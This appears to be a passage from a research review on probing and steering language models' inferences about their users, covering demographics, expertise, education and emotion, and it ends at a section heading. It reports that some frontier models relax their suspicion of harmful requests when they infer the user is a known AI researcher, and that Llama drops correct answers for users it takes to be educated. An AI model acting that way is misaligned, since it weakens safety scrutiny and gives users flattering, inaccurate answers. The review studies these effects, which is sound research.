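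Chen and colleagues also applied a gender probe, trained only on synthetic conversations, to Reddit comments by people who had reported their gender. It was right 89.5 percent of the time. The probe must have learned something that holds outside role-play, but that could be the writers' subjects and vocabulary rather than their gender. A word-count classifier trained on the same synthetic conversations would be the right comparison. The synthetic data also had clear faults, and the researchers had to drop a non-binary category because the conversations and the resulting classifiers confused it with sexual orientation.

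Steering experiments usually impose a change that no user caused. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) instead compared matched conversations with and without a demographic cue. In five models, the shift in a localized part of the hidden states correlated with the change in the model's recommendations, at up to 0.87. Removing the signal for a cue could suppress its influence, often more effectively than a prompt telling the model to ignore demographics. When a conversation contained several cues, their internal signals roughly added up but their effects on the output did not, so a stronger signal doesn't imply a proportionally larger change in the reply.

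Most of this research uses open models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, because researchers need access to the hidden states. The evidence for the strongest models comes from their behavior. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, reports that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can act differently when they infer that the user is a well-known AI researcher. For example, they may be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. The effects vary by model and by the person recognized. These results show that a model's inference about who the user is can affect its behavior, but not how the model stores that inference.

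### When the inferred user is wrong

A model's representation of its user can be false and still affect its replies. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, criticize Chen and colleagues' role-played conversations because the model that wrote them conveyed the users' traits mostly through stereotypes. A probe trained on such conversations can't separate what a user has disclosed from what the model assumes.

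To separate the two, Neplenbroek and colleagues built 14,000 conversations from templates. The simulated user either stated a trait at the start, such as being 16, or gave no personal information. The user then asked, over six more rounds, about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits that were either neutral or stereotypically linked to a group. The researchers trained their probes only on the introductions and included a "no information" category, so that a probe could leave the user's group undecided.

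Stereotyped interests often shifted the probes' output even when the user stated no trait. In conversations with stereotypically Asian content, the probe of Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 7.4 percent in neutral conversations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from 0 to 24.6 percent. When the user asked a direct question such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2 percent of their answers. But the stereotype did appear in some indirect answers. After such a conversation, when the user asked for a story about a festival from "my culture", Llama's story included Korean street food and K-pop.

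Stereotypes sometimes outweighed what users had said about themselves. For Gemma's non-binary users, white users, and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe predicted the stereotyped group 56 to 74 percent of the time and the stated group 24 to 39 percent. Llama's probe predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6 percent of conversations. Steering toward the stated group usually corrected this. But when users had stated nothing, steering toward "no information" made the models mention the stereotyped group even more often in indirect answers, although the probe could identify conversations without personal information.

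These errors raise the question of what a user probe should predict. Choi and colleagues, most of them at the research organization Transluce, argue that it should predict the user implied by the model's behavior, which they call the model's "revealed belief". For example, to find out which nationality a model assumes, they ask it "Where can I renew my driver's license?" and see which country's offices it recommends.

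They used such answers to train a decoder, a second copy of the language model that answers questions about the first copy's hidden states. During training, the first copy receives a background instruction about the user, such as how often they exercise, followed by a question about daily calories. The decoder receives only the hidden states from the calorie question and has to answer a question such as "What does the model think the user's exercise frequency is?" Because the questions are in ordinary language, a researcher can ask about traits that were not in the training data.

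Choi and colleagues tested the decoder on real conversations from PRISM, whose participants completed a demographic survey. For Llama 3.1 8B, the decoder's answers matched the gender users reported 61 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for asking the model directly. They matched the gender implied by the model's own writing 73 percent of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on users' reported gender did. A probe trained on facts about users can therefore miss what the model has inferred.

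Finding out what a model infers is also difficult. When Choi and colleagues asked the Llama models to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whatever the conversation contained. Asking for a Wikipedia-style biography box or an obituary worked better for gender in the 8-billion-parameter model, but they found no request that worked better for the other traits or for the 70-billion-parameter model.

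Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, asked the model multiple-choice questions about its user. The questions covered 13 attributes, including education, the sophistication of the user's reasoning, and emotional state (neutral, stressed, frustrated, angry, sad or excited). To reduce the influence of answer order and wording, they varied both and averaged the probabilities the model gave each option.

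Holmov and colleagues then compared two ways of training probes. They trained one set on artificial statements placed before an unrelated task, such as "I don't have much money" before a question about tax returns. These probes had a macro F1 of 0.98 to 0.99 on similar prompts. When applied to text without inserted cues to predict the model's own multiple-choice answers, they scored only 0.39 to 0.43, where chance was about 0.34. The second set, trained on those answers, scored 0.70 to 0.72 on the same text.

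The comparison somewhat exaggerates the failure, because the labels changed along with the text. The artificial statements have a known correct answer, while the labels for the other texts record the model's guess. Only about half of those other texts came from real conversations, and the rest were adversarial prompts. Still, a probe's near-perfect score on traits that users announce is evidently a poor guide to how well it will work when they don't announce anything. A user who writes "I'm really frustrated" is announcing an emotional state in the same way.

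### Age, and a smooth plot

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* describes a small project that trained probes to read a user's age from the final hidden state at each of the 28 layers of Llama 3.2 3B. The project used 600 of Chen and colleagues' role-played conversations, with "I think the age of this user is" added to each. The best probes were about 95 percent accurate. A PCA plot of the states at layer 20 showed a gradual progression from children to older adults.

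The plot is striking because PCA had no access to the age labels. But the added sentence prompts the model to name an age next, so the hidden states at that position should vary with that age. The age groups also discuss different topics. The author found that "I like dinosaurs and eating candy" activated the child direction and that age-related nouns had a causal effect on the probe, so the plot could show a progression of topics from dinosaurs to retirement. A reader commenting on *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it*, another posting of the project, raised both concerns and asked for results on a different kind of conversation.

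One test used 96 conversations, generated by Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which a user of another age took over after two messages. In half of them, the first user announced the change, for example when a child said that it was bedtime and his mother was taking over the computer. After an announcement, the probe switched to the new age group almost immediately. Without one, it took up to two turns on average, depending on the new user's age group. This could mean that the model updates its representation of the user quickly. But a probe that only followed the topic of the latest message would also switch quickly, because the new user might abruptly change the topic, for example by asking for help with a memo about project deadlines.

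Llama was much worse than the probe at naming the user's age. When the author asked it to choose among the four age groups, it usually answered "child", whoever the user was. Neplenbroek and colleagues saw a similar default in neutral conversations, where Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma drifted toward "child" even though the user had given no age. Steering Llama 3.2 toward the user's true age group improved its answers, but the author had to know the right answer to choose the direction. The improvement therefore doesn't show that steering helped the model use knowledge it already had. Steering toward "adult" should produce more "adult" answers, and these will be correct if the author steers that way only when the user is an adult.

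### How able the user seems

These studies use education and expertise as proxies for cognitive ability. None of them tested users' reasoning or memory, or used a clinical assessment of the kind used in dementia research.

One independent researcher trained a probe to detect a user's Python expertise from the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B. ChatGPT wrote 400 prompts about 50 programming tasks, half as an expert would and half as a novice would. None of the prompts described the user's experience. On the 20 percent of prompts held out for testing, the probe at layer 16 had an accuracy of 0.883. In a separate check on 20 prompts, the probe was right on all 20, while the model was right on 16 when asked.

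The probe had clearly also learned something other than expertise, since it classified a prompt containing only punctuation as expert-written with complete confidence. Probes on the earliest layers were very accurate too, although those layers have had little chance to combine information across the message. The researcher suspected that length or a few frequent tokens were enough to separate the generated prompts.

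The probe did badly in longer chats. After an opening message that marked the user as a novice, a single technical follow-up changed the probe's reading to "expert" with full confidence. Gemma's answers changed much less. In another chat, the researcher sent four increasingly sophisticated prompts and asked Gemma after each one whether the user was a novice or an expert. It answered "novice" every time. The probe's reading seems to have depended on the latest message, while Gemma's answers depended more on the whole conversation.

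Steering had a limited effect. Pushing a novice chat toward "expert" made the reply less wordy and added a mention of Strassen's algorithm, a faster way to multiply matrices. But when the researcher offered a choice between a simple optimization and a more complex one, Gemma chose the simple one at every steering strength from 10 to 310. Even at 310, it described that option as more approachable for beginners. The probe may have found the wrong direction, but the test was also unusually hard. The opening prompt included an explicit instruction to treat the user as a beginner for the rest of the conversation, which steering had to override. The researcher had also trained the probe on the base model and then steered the version trained to follow instructions.

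Researchers have had more success with an expertise direction in other models. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), steering toward expertise raised the reading level of replies from Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and steering away lowered it. This would happen if the models wrote more technically for expert users, but also if the direction mainly encoded long words and complex sentences. A test of expertise would therefore have to examine what the replies assume the reader knows.

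*What gives you away* reports that, in tests with pairs of sentences, altering grammar and punctuation easily changed the inferred level of education. Adding luxury terms such as "five-star" changed the inferred socioeconomic status in 6 of 10 pairs, while adding budget terms such as "cheapest" changed it in only 1 of 16. A system that relies on such cues may underestimate people who write in a second language, type on a phone or have dyslexia. It may also underestimate someone who normally writes carefully but is too upset to bother with punctuation.

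Holmov and colleagues also had the model label each user's reasoning as simple, moderate or sophisticated, which sounds closer to ability. But the label reflects the model's impression of a conversation, and a capable person asking for a pancake recipe shows little of their reasoning. On education, Llama 3.1 8B chose "university" over "school" for 94 percent of the texts, so a probe that always predicted "university" would agree with the model 94 percent of the time without distinguishing between users.

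### What Llama does when it takes the user to be educated

The clearest evidence that a user's inferred education affects a model's answers comes from an arithmetic experiment in *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated*, which builds on Chen and colleagues' work with Llama-2-13b-chat. In each conversation, the user asks a grade-school math problem and Llama answers correctly. The user then insists on a wrong answer without giving a reason. In the paper's example, a woman has 16 eggs, uses seven and sells the rest for $2 each. Llama answers that she makes $18, and the user replies that the answer is 22.

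The author ran 1,000 such problems while steering Llama toward or away from the inference that the user had a college education. As a control, the author steered Llama by the same amount in a random direction. After a reader objected that deferring to a knowledgeable user can be sensible, the author ran a smaller follow-up with the answers switched, so that Llama was wrong and the user was right.

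| Steering | Llama accepts the user's wrong answer | Llama accepts the user's right answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 86% | 24 points |
| Toward "educated" | 97% | 99.5% | 2.5 points |
| Away from "educated" | 39% | 64% | 25 points |
| Random direction | No change | 85% | About the same as with no steering |

The difference column roughly measures how much the correctness of the user's answer affected whether Llama accepted it. Without steering, Llama was 24 points more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. Steering toward "educated" removed nearly all of that difference, and Llama agreed with almost anything. Steering away from "educated" preserved the difference but made Llama less likely to accept either right or wrong answers. A user whom Llama took to be uneducated would therefore be better protected from their own mistakes but have more of their right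 answers rejected.

The reader objected that a coding assistant should give more weight to a good programmer than to someone with no idea what they are doing. That seems right for questions the assistant can't easily check. The author replied that Llama could have redone the arithmetic, and that its concessions were shortest in the "educated" condition, which suggests it wasn't rechecking. The user's education might reasonably affect whether the model checks its work on a problem this easy to verify, but it shouldn't affect the answer after checking.

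The random push rules out the possibility that any disturbance of that size makes Llama give in, but it doesn't establish that the direction represents education specifically. The role-played college graduates may have written more formally or confidently than the other users, and Llama might be responding to that style. Steering along the age, gender and socioeconomic directions in the same conversations would help tell these explanations apart. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and current models may not respond this strongly.

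### What steering adds to a probe's accuracy

Steering is stronger evidence than decoding because it can show that the model doesn't use the feature a probe has found. Suppose that role-played graduates write longer messages than role-played school leavers. Hidden states may carry information about length, so a probe could use it to predict education even if length had no influence on how the model treated the user. Adding the probe's direction to the hidden states would then be unlikely to make the model more deferential. If steering along an "education" direction does change how readily the model defers, and steering along a random direction doesn't, length is a poor explanation for what the probe detects.

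Holmov and colleagues provide the most systematic comparison. They compressed each hidden state to 128 numbers and trained the compression so that adding the result to a copy of the model that had not seen the conversation made the copy give the same answers about the user as the original. They then steered the model with the average difference between the compressed states of two groups of users, such as those the model classified as male and female. For comparison, they also steered with the same difference computed from ordinary hidden states, and with random directions. The table shows how often each method switched the model's multiple-choice answer about the user.

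| Model | Compressed user representation | Ordinary hidden states | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

Directions from ordinary hidden states were only modestly better than random ones for steering, even though probes on those states were slightly more accurate than probes on the compressed version. Choi and colleagues similarly found that a decoder using a single middle layer identified users' traits about as well as one using every layer, but worked poorly for steering. Good decoding therefore doesn't guarantee effective steering, and a failed steering attempt, such as the one with the Python probe, doesn't prove that the model lacks a representation of the user.

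The successful attempts were not very selective. In Llama, steering one attribute also changed the answers about the other 12 attributes 37 percent of the time on average. Traits are related in real life, so a model that infers a higher income might reasonably infer more education too. But this overlap means an effect of steering "education" could come from income, age or formality. Yan and colleagues likewise found that how well one trait's influence could be removed while leaving the others intact depended heavily on the model and the trait.

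Researchers also choose how strongly to alter the hidden state. Holmov and colleagues tried strengths up to about twice the hidden state's average size and reported the best-performing strength for each method. A large artificial change can show that a direction can influence the reply without showing that the small differences between real users do so. Yan and colleagues' matched conversations are valuable here because a cue in the text, rather than a researcher's edit, produced the internal change that tracked the recommendations.

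Even an ideal steering experiment cannot show whether the model's reading of the user is accurate. In the arithmetic experiment, the author kept the user's messages the same but made Llama treat their writer as a graduate or as someone with little schooling. Both settings changed the replies, though at most one could have been true of any given person. Similarly, if steering along a direction for stress or poor reasoning makes a chatbot's replies gentler or simpler, the chatbot adapts to something it infers about the user. Only information from the user can show whether that inference is correct.

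## The case that probes read wording

A probe can predict a user's education accurately even if the language model has no internal representation of the user. Suppose graduates write "dissertation" and "methodology", while users with little schooling write "gonna" and "dunno". A program that counts words can tell the two groups apart. Hidden states preserve most of the information in the words, because the model needs that information to write a reply, so a probe can use the same clues. If the word counter and the probe are both right 96 percent of the time, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model represents the user.

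This objection applies to the probes' accuracy. It doesn't explain why steering along a probe's direction changes a model's replies, so the steering experiments need separate arguments.

### Measuring what the wording gives away

Garg turned the objection into a calculation that places a probe's score between two reference points. The floor, or wording baseline, is the best score that a restricted description of the input allows, such as a list of word counts. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the headroom, and U is the share of it that the probe recovers:

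U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If word counts score 0.60, the best possible score from the full input is 0.90, and the probe scores 0.75, then U is 0.5. U is negative if the probe scores lower than word counts do.

For numerical targets, Garg defines the floor as 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T), where T is the target and O is the restricted description. This is the share of the variance in T that O explains. The ceiling uses the same formula with the full input in place of O. For categories such as gender, Garg uses accuracy instead.

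A probe's score is weak evidence of what the model can infer when there is little headroom between the floor (the score achievable from wording alone) and the ceiling (the best score the message allows). If a role-played user writes "as a retired teacher", the words already reveal the user's age group, so the floor rises toward the ceiling. If a user asks only how long to boil an egg, the message reveals almost nothing about age, so the ceiling falls toward the floor.

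Garg demonstrated the effect of a falling ceiling with small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies. On a new kind of data, the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe's R² (the share of a quantity's variation that a prediction accounts for) also fell, from 0.64 to 0.40, but U rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82, so the lower R² was not evidence that the model's representation had got worse. Similarly, a mood probe may do worse on short messages than on long rants because short messages contain less information about mood.

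### Four traits that the wording already reveals

Garg applied this method to the role-played conversations that Chen and colleagues had used to train their user probes, 2,900 to 4,500 for each trait. The baseline counted words, pairs of words and strings of two to four characters, and weighted them by TF-IDF, which gives more weight to those that appear in few conversations. A linear classifier predicted the trait from these weighted counts. The table compares this baseline with Chen and colleagues' "reading" probes, which relied on an added sentence about the user, and their "control" probes, which did not.

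| Trait | Chance | Wording baseline (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe | Baseline trained on GPT-3.5's conversations, tested on Llama 2's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 | No data |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

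Every reading probe scored within the baseline's interval, and every control probe scored below the baseline. A baseline that used only the user's messages did about as well, scoring 0.91 to 0.98, so the clues are in what the role-played users wrote.

Gender has the most headroom of the four traits. Garg couldn't estimate the ceiling and set it to 1, the highest possible accuracy. The rounded figures in the table give a U of (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92), or 0.25, and Garg's unrounded figures give 0.27. These values are too uncertain to show that the probe recovers about a quarter of what the wording misses, because the baseline's interval runs from 0.89 to 0.94, and U is 0.45 at the low end and 0 at the high end.

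U is even less stable for age, where the headroom is only two points. That is 12 to 18 conversations in a test set of 580 to 900, about the size Garg used. The control probe for age is only about two points less accurate than the baseline, yet its U is −0.78. For these traits, Garg therefore relies on comparing accuracies directly.

The last column of the table shows whether the baseline learned signs of the trait or habits of the model that wrote the conversations. Accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 when the generating model changed, and Garg concludes that the baseline relied partly on the generating model's style. Most of the fall for gender, though, probably happened because Llama 2 made its users' gender less obvious. A baseline trained and tested only on Llama 2's conversations scored 0.77, almost the same as 0.76. Changing the model lowered accuracy more for age (from 0.93 to 0.88)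 and socioeconomic status (from 0.97 to 0.90), which fits Garg's explanation better. It would be useful to test the probes with the same change, because a probe that stayed above 0.90 on gender while the baseline fell to 0.76 would have found something more general than word frequencies.

Some probes do pass this kind of test. Garg also examined published probes that separate true statements from false ones. These probes scored 0.97 on statements about Spanish translations, while a baseline trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller scored 0.49, or chance. Predicting the coordinates of places around the world from the spelling of their names alone gave an R² of 0.61, while probes of two Llama 2 models reached 0.88 and 0.91. Since probes can pass the test, the result for user traits reflects something about those conversations rather than a baseline that no probe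 could beat.

Garg cautions that the result doesn't show that the language model has no model of the user. Role-played users are almost bound to reveal their assigned traits, so the probes' accuracy can't show whether the language model has one. A better test would use conversations in which simple word counts don't reveal the trait. Viégas and Wattenberg's sentences about car owners come closer to meeting this condition.

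Another reason not to count the control probes' low scores against the model is that each probe reads the hidden state at only one position, while the word counter uses the whole conversation. A fairer comparison would train one classifier on word counts and another on word counts plus hidden states. If the second did better, the hidden states would contain useful information that the word counts don't. Garg made this comparison on simulated data and on a model that plays the board game Othello, but not on user traits.

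### Where hidden states beat word counts

Hidden states have more room to improve on word counts when the target is emotion, at least in people's short accounts of events. *From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) compared the two methods on 4,000 such accounts, 400 for each of ten emotions. Some accounts name the feeling, such as one that begins "I was scared when I saw a mountain lion", while others don't, such as "Passing of my mother", labeled "devastated". The researchers averaged the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B over each account's tokens and chose the best layer by cross-validation on 80 percent of the accounts.

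On the remaining accounts, the probe was right 63.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.6 percent for a TF-IDF baseline and 10 percent for chance. A probe on the averaged token embeddings, before any layer had processed them, scored 54.5 percent. Since the embeddings did no better than word counts, the first probe's nine-point advantage probably comes from the way the layers combine words in context.

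The probe's nine-point gain is about 20 percent of the headroom if the ceiling is 100 percent. The real ceiling must be lower, because someone whose mother has died could reasonably be labeled either "sad" or "devastated". If the best possible reader could match only 75 percent of the labels, the gain would be 44 percent of the headroom.

Bollepally and colleagues also trained classifiers to separate each pair of emotions. The table shows some of these pairs. The last column is the gain divided by the baseline's error rate, which equals U with a ceiling of 100 percent.

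| Pair | Hidden states | Word counts | Gain | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afraid and terrified | 60.3% | 61.4% | −1.1 points | None |
| Angry and furious | 60.9% | 57.2% | +3.7 | 9% |
| Devastated and sad | 75.5% | 66.7% | +8.7 | 26% |
| Sad and hopeful | 97.5% | 88.1% | +9.4 | 79% |
| Furious and grateful | 98.0% | 87.5% | +10.5 | 84% |

The probe did no better than word counts at telling "afraid" from "terrified". These labels differ mainly in intensity, and a person who met a mountain lion at night might choose either, so even a perfect reader might not score much above 60 percent. The result is only weak evidence that the model can't represent the difference. "Devastated" and "sad" also differ in intensity, but the probe clearly did better than word counts on that pair. The model may represent how serious an event is in a way that individual words don't reveal.

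Hidden states have less of an advantage over word counts when the vocabulary is distinctive. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports this comparison in AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Word counts reached 0.90 to 0.98 at detecting toxic text and attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which tend to contain slurs or telltale phrases. On sentiment, which often depends on how words combine, as in "not bad", word counts reached 0.83 and a method based on hidden states reached 0.97.

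Similarly, *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) predicted scores for the states of mind in texts. Sentence embeddings from two models gave an R² of 0.74 and 0.79, compared with 0.44 for word counts. By contrast, a probe that distinguishes venting from requests for advice would probably have to beat a high baseline, because words such as "hate" and "should" already separate the two well.

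Researchers can also choose texts whose wording points to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this for probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. On ordinary requests, the probe of Llama 3.1 8B scored 94 percent and a classifier using word counts scored 83 percent. On 220 deceptive requests, the probe fell to 60 percent and the classifier to 39 percent. The probe's lead grew, so it had learned something beyond surface cues, but it lost about a third of its accuracy when those cues pointed to the wrong answer. An equivalent test for user traits might have experts write plainly and novices use jargon.

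### Changing one feature of a message at a time

*What gives you away* directly measured which features of a message change probes' estimates about the user. The author took 48 neutral messages about travel, cooking, health and other everyday subjects, and made 520 minimal pairs by changing one feature at a time. Five probes on Llama 3.2 3B estimated the user's age, gender, education, socioeconomic status and mood from both versions in each pair. The author measured the change in logits, the scores that a probe converts into probabilities, and compared it with the change caused by random edits.

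Emojis shifted the gender probe's output more than any other edit, by 0.62 logits on average, compared with 0.035 for random edits. Adding one emoji changed the predicted gender in 15 percent of the relevant messages, always from male to female. It also changed the predicted socioeconomic status in 25 percent of pairs and the predicted mood in 50 percent. Moving the emoji to the middle of the message preserved 89 percent of the effect on predicted gender and socioeconomic status, so the effect did not come mainly from the emoji being next to the token that the probe reads.

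Grammar was the strongest stylistic cue for education. One edit toward more complex grammar raised the probe's reading by around 17 percent. Typing in lowercase or leaving out punctuation lowered the predicted level in 7 percent of cases. Typos changed it in 8 percent of cases, nearly always lowering it. Expanding contractions or switching to British spelling had almost no effect on any probe. The mood probe responded most to explicit emotional framing, but slang and emojis also affected it. The author notes that this probe only partly separates the user's emotion from the tone of the conversation.

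The pattern was similar in three other models, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. The author retrained the probes for each model, probably on the same kind of role-played conversations, so some of the agreement may reflect stereotypes in the probes' training data rather than something all the models have learned.

A probe that responds to style may still be reading more than wording, because a person guessing who wrote a message would also consider emojis and grammar, and so would a good user model. Phrases that mention a spouse are a better test. The gender probe gave "My husband and I" a 0.97 probability of coming from a man, slightly more than the 0.95 it gave "My wife and I". The author explained in reply to a comment that mentioning a sister, a brother or a person with a gendered name also shifted the reading toward that person's gender. A probe that relied on associations with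 gendered words would behave this way. However, "I have a husband" produced a female reading, so the probe doesn't treat "husband" the same way in every sentence.

The readings also depend on a strong default. The probe gave a neutral message a 0.94 probability of coming from a man. Adding "As a dad of three" raised this to 0.996, and "as a mum of three" lowered it only to about 0.5. Each phrase moved the probe by 2.75 logits, in opposite directions. One commenter suspected that the default came from the probe's constant term rather than the model. The author answered that the original training data had equal numbers of men and women, and that the model itself guessed "male" 78 percent of the time after a neutral message. The probe guessed "male" 85 percent of the time, so it may add some bias of its own. A change in such a probe's reading is therefore more informative than the reading itself.

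In one example, a reading based only on wording seems to have changed how the model treated the user. A user asked how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight. Adding an emoji switched the gender reading from male to female, and the reply put more emphasis on anxiety and reassurance. When the author kept the emoji but steered the hidden states back toward "male", that emphasis disappeared.

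The same concern applies to readings of a user's ability. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) used probes to measure models' impressions of a prompt writer's warmth and competence, and examined how content, style and dialect affect those impressions. The probes' readings predicted the quality of the reply and how much it hedged. If dialect lowers the competence reading, people could get worse answers because of how they write.

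### Emotional texts without emotion words

The main reply to the wording objection comes from experiments on text without emotion words. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) used 96 short vignettes that evoke an emotion only through events and behavior. In one, a woman's kitchen table is set for two, with one plate untouched and a man's photo beside a small urn. The vignettes covered eight emotions, each in three kinds of situation, so grief could follow a death, a ruined career or the end of a relationship. Each vignette had a neutral counterpart on the same subject. For comparison, Keeman used 80 accounts that contained emotion words.

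Keeman trained probes on six versions of Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The probes separated emotional vignettes from neutral ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999 or 1.000 in every model, and reached that level in the first 9 to 38 percent of the layers. When the probes had to identify which of eight emotions a vignette expressed, the AUROC was at least 0.999 with emotion words, but without them it was 0.93 to 0.95 in the 1-billion-parameter models and 0.98 to 0.99 in the larger ones. Keeman concludes that detecting emotion in a text and naming the emotion are separate processes, and that only naming depends partly on emotion words.

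Two checks support the claim that the probes found more than keywords. First, Keeman tested whether the probe was detecting rich storytelling by writing 24 vivid but unemotional descriptions of subjects such as watchmaking and tidal flats. The probe classified none of them as emotional, and the average probability it gave was 0.04. Second, probes trained on the accounts, which contain emotion words, identified the emotions in the vignettes, which don't, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.94. A probe that had learned only to spot words such as "furious" would have failed on the vignettes.

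The evidence for two separate processes is weaker. Keeman copied hidden states from texts with emotion words into the model as it processed vignettes, and counted a copy as successful if it caused a shift toward the copied text's emotion. The success rate was 100 percent when the two texts expressed different emotions and 75 to 87.5 percent when they expressed the same one. Keeman interprets this as evidence that the copy transfers a general signal that the text is emotional, which then helps the model name the vignette's own emotion. But given how Keeman defines success, a 100 percent rate would suggest that the copy transfers the specific emotion too. The results also cover only 17 pairs with different emotions and 8 with the same one.

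A single process could also produce the accuracy gap between the two tasks, because choosing among eight options is harder than choosing between two.

Removing emotion words doesn't remove all the clues in the wording. Keeman's *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), a larger collection, pairs 192 vignettes with 192 matched neutral texts. In one vignette, a father discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, the fund has grown and the father updates a spreadsheet. The people and objects are the same, but only the vignette mentions a "withdrawal" and a "zero balance".

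Keeman ran VADER, a standard program that scores sentiment from a list of words, on both the vignettes and the neutral texts. It found a clear difference between them, although the words responsible, such as "death", "died" and "wrong", did not name emotions. Keeman's reported statistics imply that VADER separated the two sets with an AUROC of about 0.69. A ready-made emotion classifier that takes context into account did only slightly better, at 0.73.

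That classifier also named the correct emotion for only 5.2 percent of the vignettes, compared with 82.5 percent of the accounts with emotion words. The 5.2 percent is below chance, probably because the classifier often chose "neutral". On average, it gave the vignettes a probability of only 0.44 of being emotional. The result shows how much an existing classifier can depend on keywords, but it doesn't measure how much information the rest of the wording contains. A word-count classifier trained on the vignettes would measure this, but Keeman reports only ready-made tools and word lists.

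*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) ran a closely related test on different stories, using static word vectors. A word's static vector is a fixed list of numbers that summarizes which words tend to appear near it in a large body of text, so "urn" has the same vector in a story about a funeral and in one about a museum. Barenholtz represented each story by the average of its words' vectors, which discards word order.

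Another researcher had used a Qwen model to generate the stories for 12 emotions. The prompt followed the instructions that Sofroniew and colleagues had given Claude, which forbid using the emotion's name or direct synonyms. On topics left out of training, the averaged vectors identified the right emotion 41 to 51 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent for guessing. Their AUROC was 0.84 to 0.88. Even without any training stories, a direction built from the vector for the emotion's name was right 28 to 33 percent of the time. A story about grief uses many words that appear near "grief" elsewhere, even if the word itself is missing.

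Barenholtz found the same in text by human writers. Removing every Reddit comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the average AUROC by only about one point, from 0.79–0.82 to 0.78–0.81. Banning keywords is therefore a much weaker control than it appears. Keeman's transfer result has the same problem, because static vectors also connect "furious" with the words people use to describe infuriating events. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) reports that demographic probes still worked when users wrote "as a father" or "as a mother" instead of stating their gender. This result has the same problem, because "father" and "man" appear in similar contexts.

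The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. On sentences about pain, an earlier review found that keyword counts reached an AUROC of at most 0.73 and concluded that language models were not just responding to vocabulary. Barenholtz's averaged vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88, which closes about half of the gap between keyword counts and 25 language models, which scored 0.91 to 1.00. Near-perfect results, such as the 99.9 percent that Dokme and colleagues report for emotional rewrites, are hard to interpret without a similar baseline.

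Static vectors encode a good deal about what words mean, so matching their performance takes more than spotting keywords. But they don't capture how the words in a particular text fit together. Word meanings alone can't explain why Sofroniew and colleagues' "afraid" vector became more active as the dose of Tylenol rose, since the rest of the wording stayed almost the same. Tests like this, where the meaning changes much more than the vocabulary, are better evidence that a model has understood a situation.

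Keeman reports a result that might also support this case. Disabling attention at layer 9 of the small Llama model lowered its accuracy by 52.5 percent on texts with emotion words and by 91.7 percent on the vignettes. Attention combines information from different words, so the larger drop may mean that the vignettes require more of this combining. But attention also carries information about single words to the position where the model answers, so the result is inconclusive.

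The vignettes have other limitations. Keeman wrote all of them and did not have other people confirm which emotion each one evokes. The prompt asked the model to classify emotions and gave it two worked examples, although removing the examples made no difference in the one model Keeman checked. In four of the six models, the hidden states clustered more by whether a text contained emotion words than by which emotion it expressed. Keeman also tested whether texts about the same emotion resembled each other across different situations. None of the 48 tests was significant after correction for the number of tests, but with only four vignettes per situation, they were unlikely to detect an effect of the size observed.

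Finally, every vignette in both collections is in the third person. A probe can detect the father's rage about the college fund even if nothing in the text describes the user. Keeman notes that first-person texts might work differently and would need a separate set of vignettes.

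## Whether the model ties the emotion to the user

One chatbot user might write, "I am desperate." Another might write, "My sister is desperate." A third, who is working on a play, might ask for help editing a desperate king's speech. All three messages contain desperation, but only the first user reports feeling it. The second may be worried or just annoyed, and the third may be in a good mood.

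A model could represent the desperation in each message, and write a good reply, without recording that the user is desperate. On this third view of emotion probes, hidden states contain emotional information that word counts miss, but a probe that finds this information has not necessarily found a representation of the user's emotional state.

### Why the owner of an emotion is harder to represent

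Suppose a model had one direction for each emotion and one for each person, and simply added up the directions for whatever a message mentioned. "I am calm and my sister is desperate" would give:

h = calm + user + desperate + sister

"I am desperate and my sister is calm" would give the same sum, so no probe could tell the two messages apart. Real models take account of word order, but the example shows that having directions for "desperate" and "user" isn't enough, because the model also has to connect them. It could have a separate direction for "the user is desperate". Or it could leave the desperation in the hidden states of the words about the sister and use attention to look it up when the reply needs it. In that case, a probe at the end of the message might detect desperation but not whose it is.

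In venting text, the upset person is usually the writer, so a probe trained on it could score perfectly without separating the user's emotion from anyone else's. In *What gives you away*, mood was the only one of the five traits whose probe wasn't clearly specific to the user.

### How Anthropic built its emotion vectors

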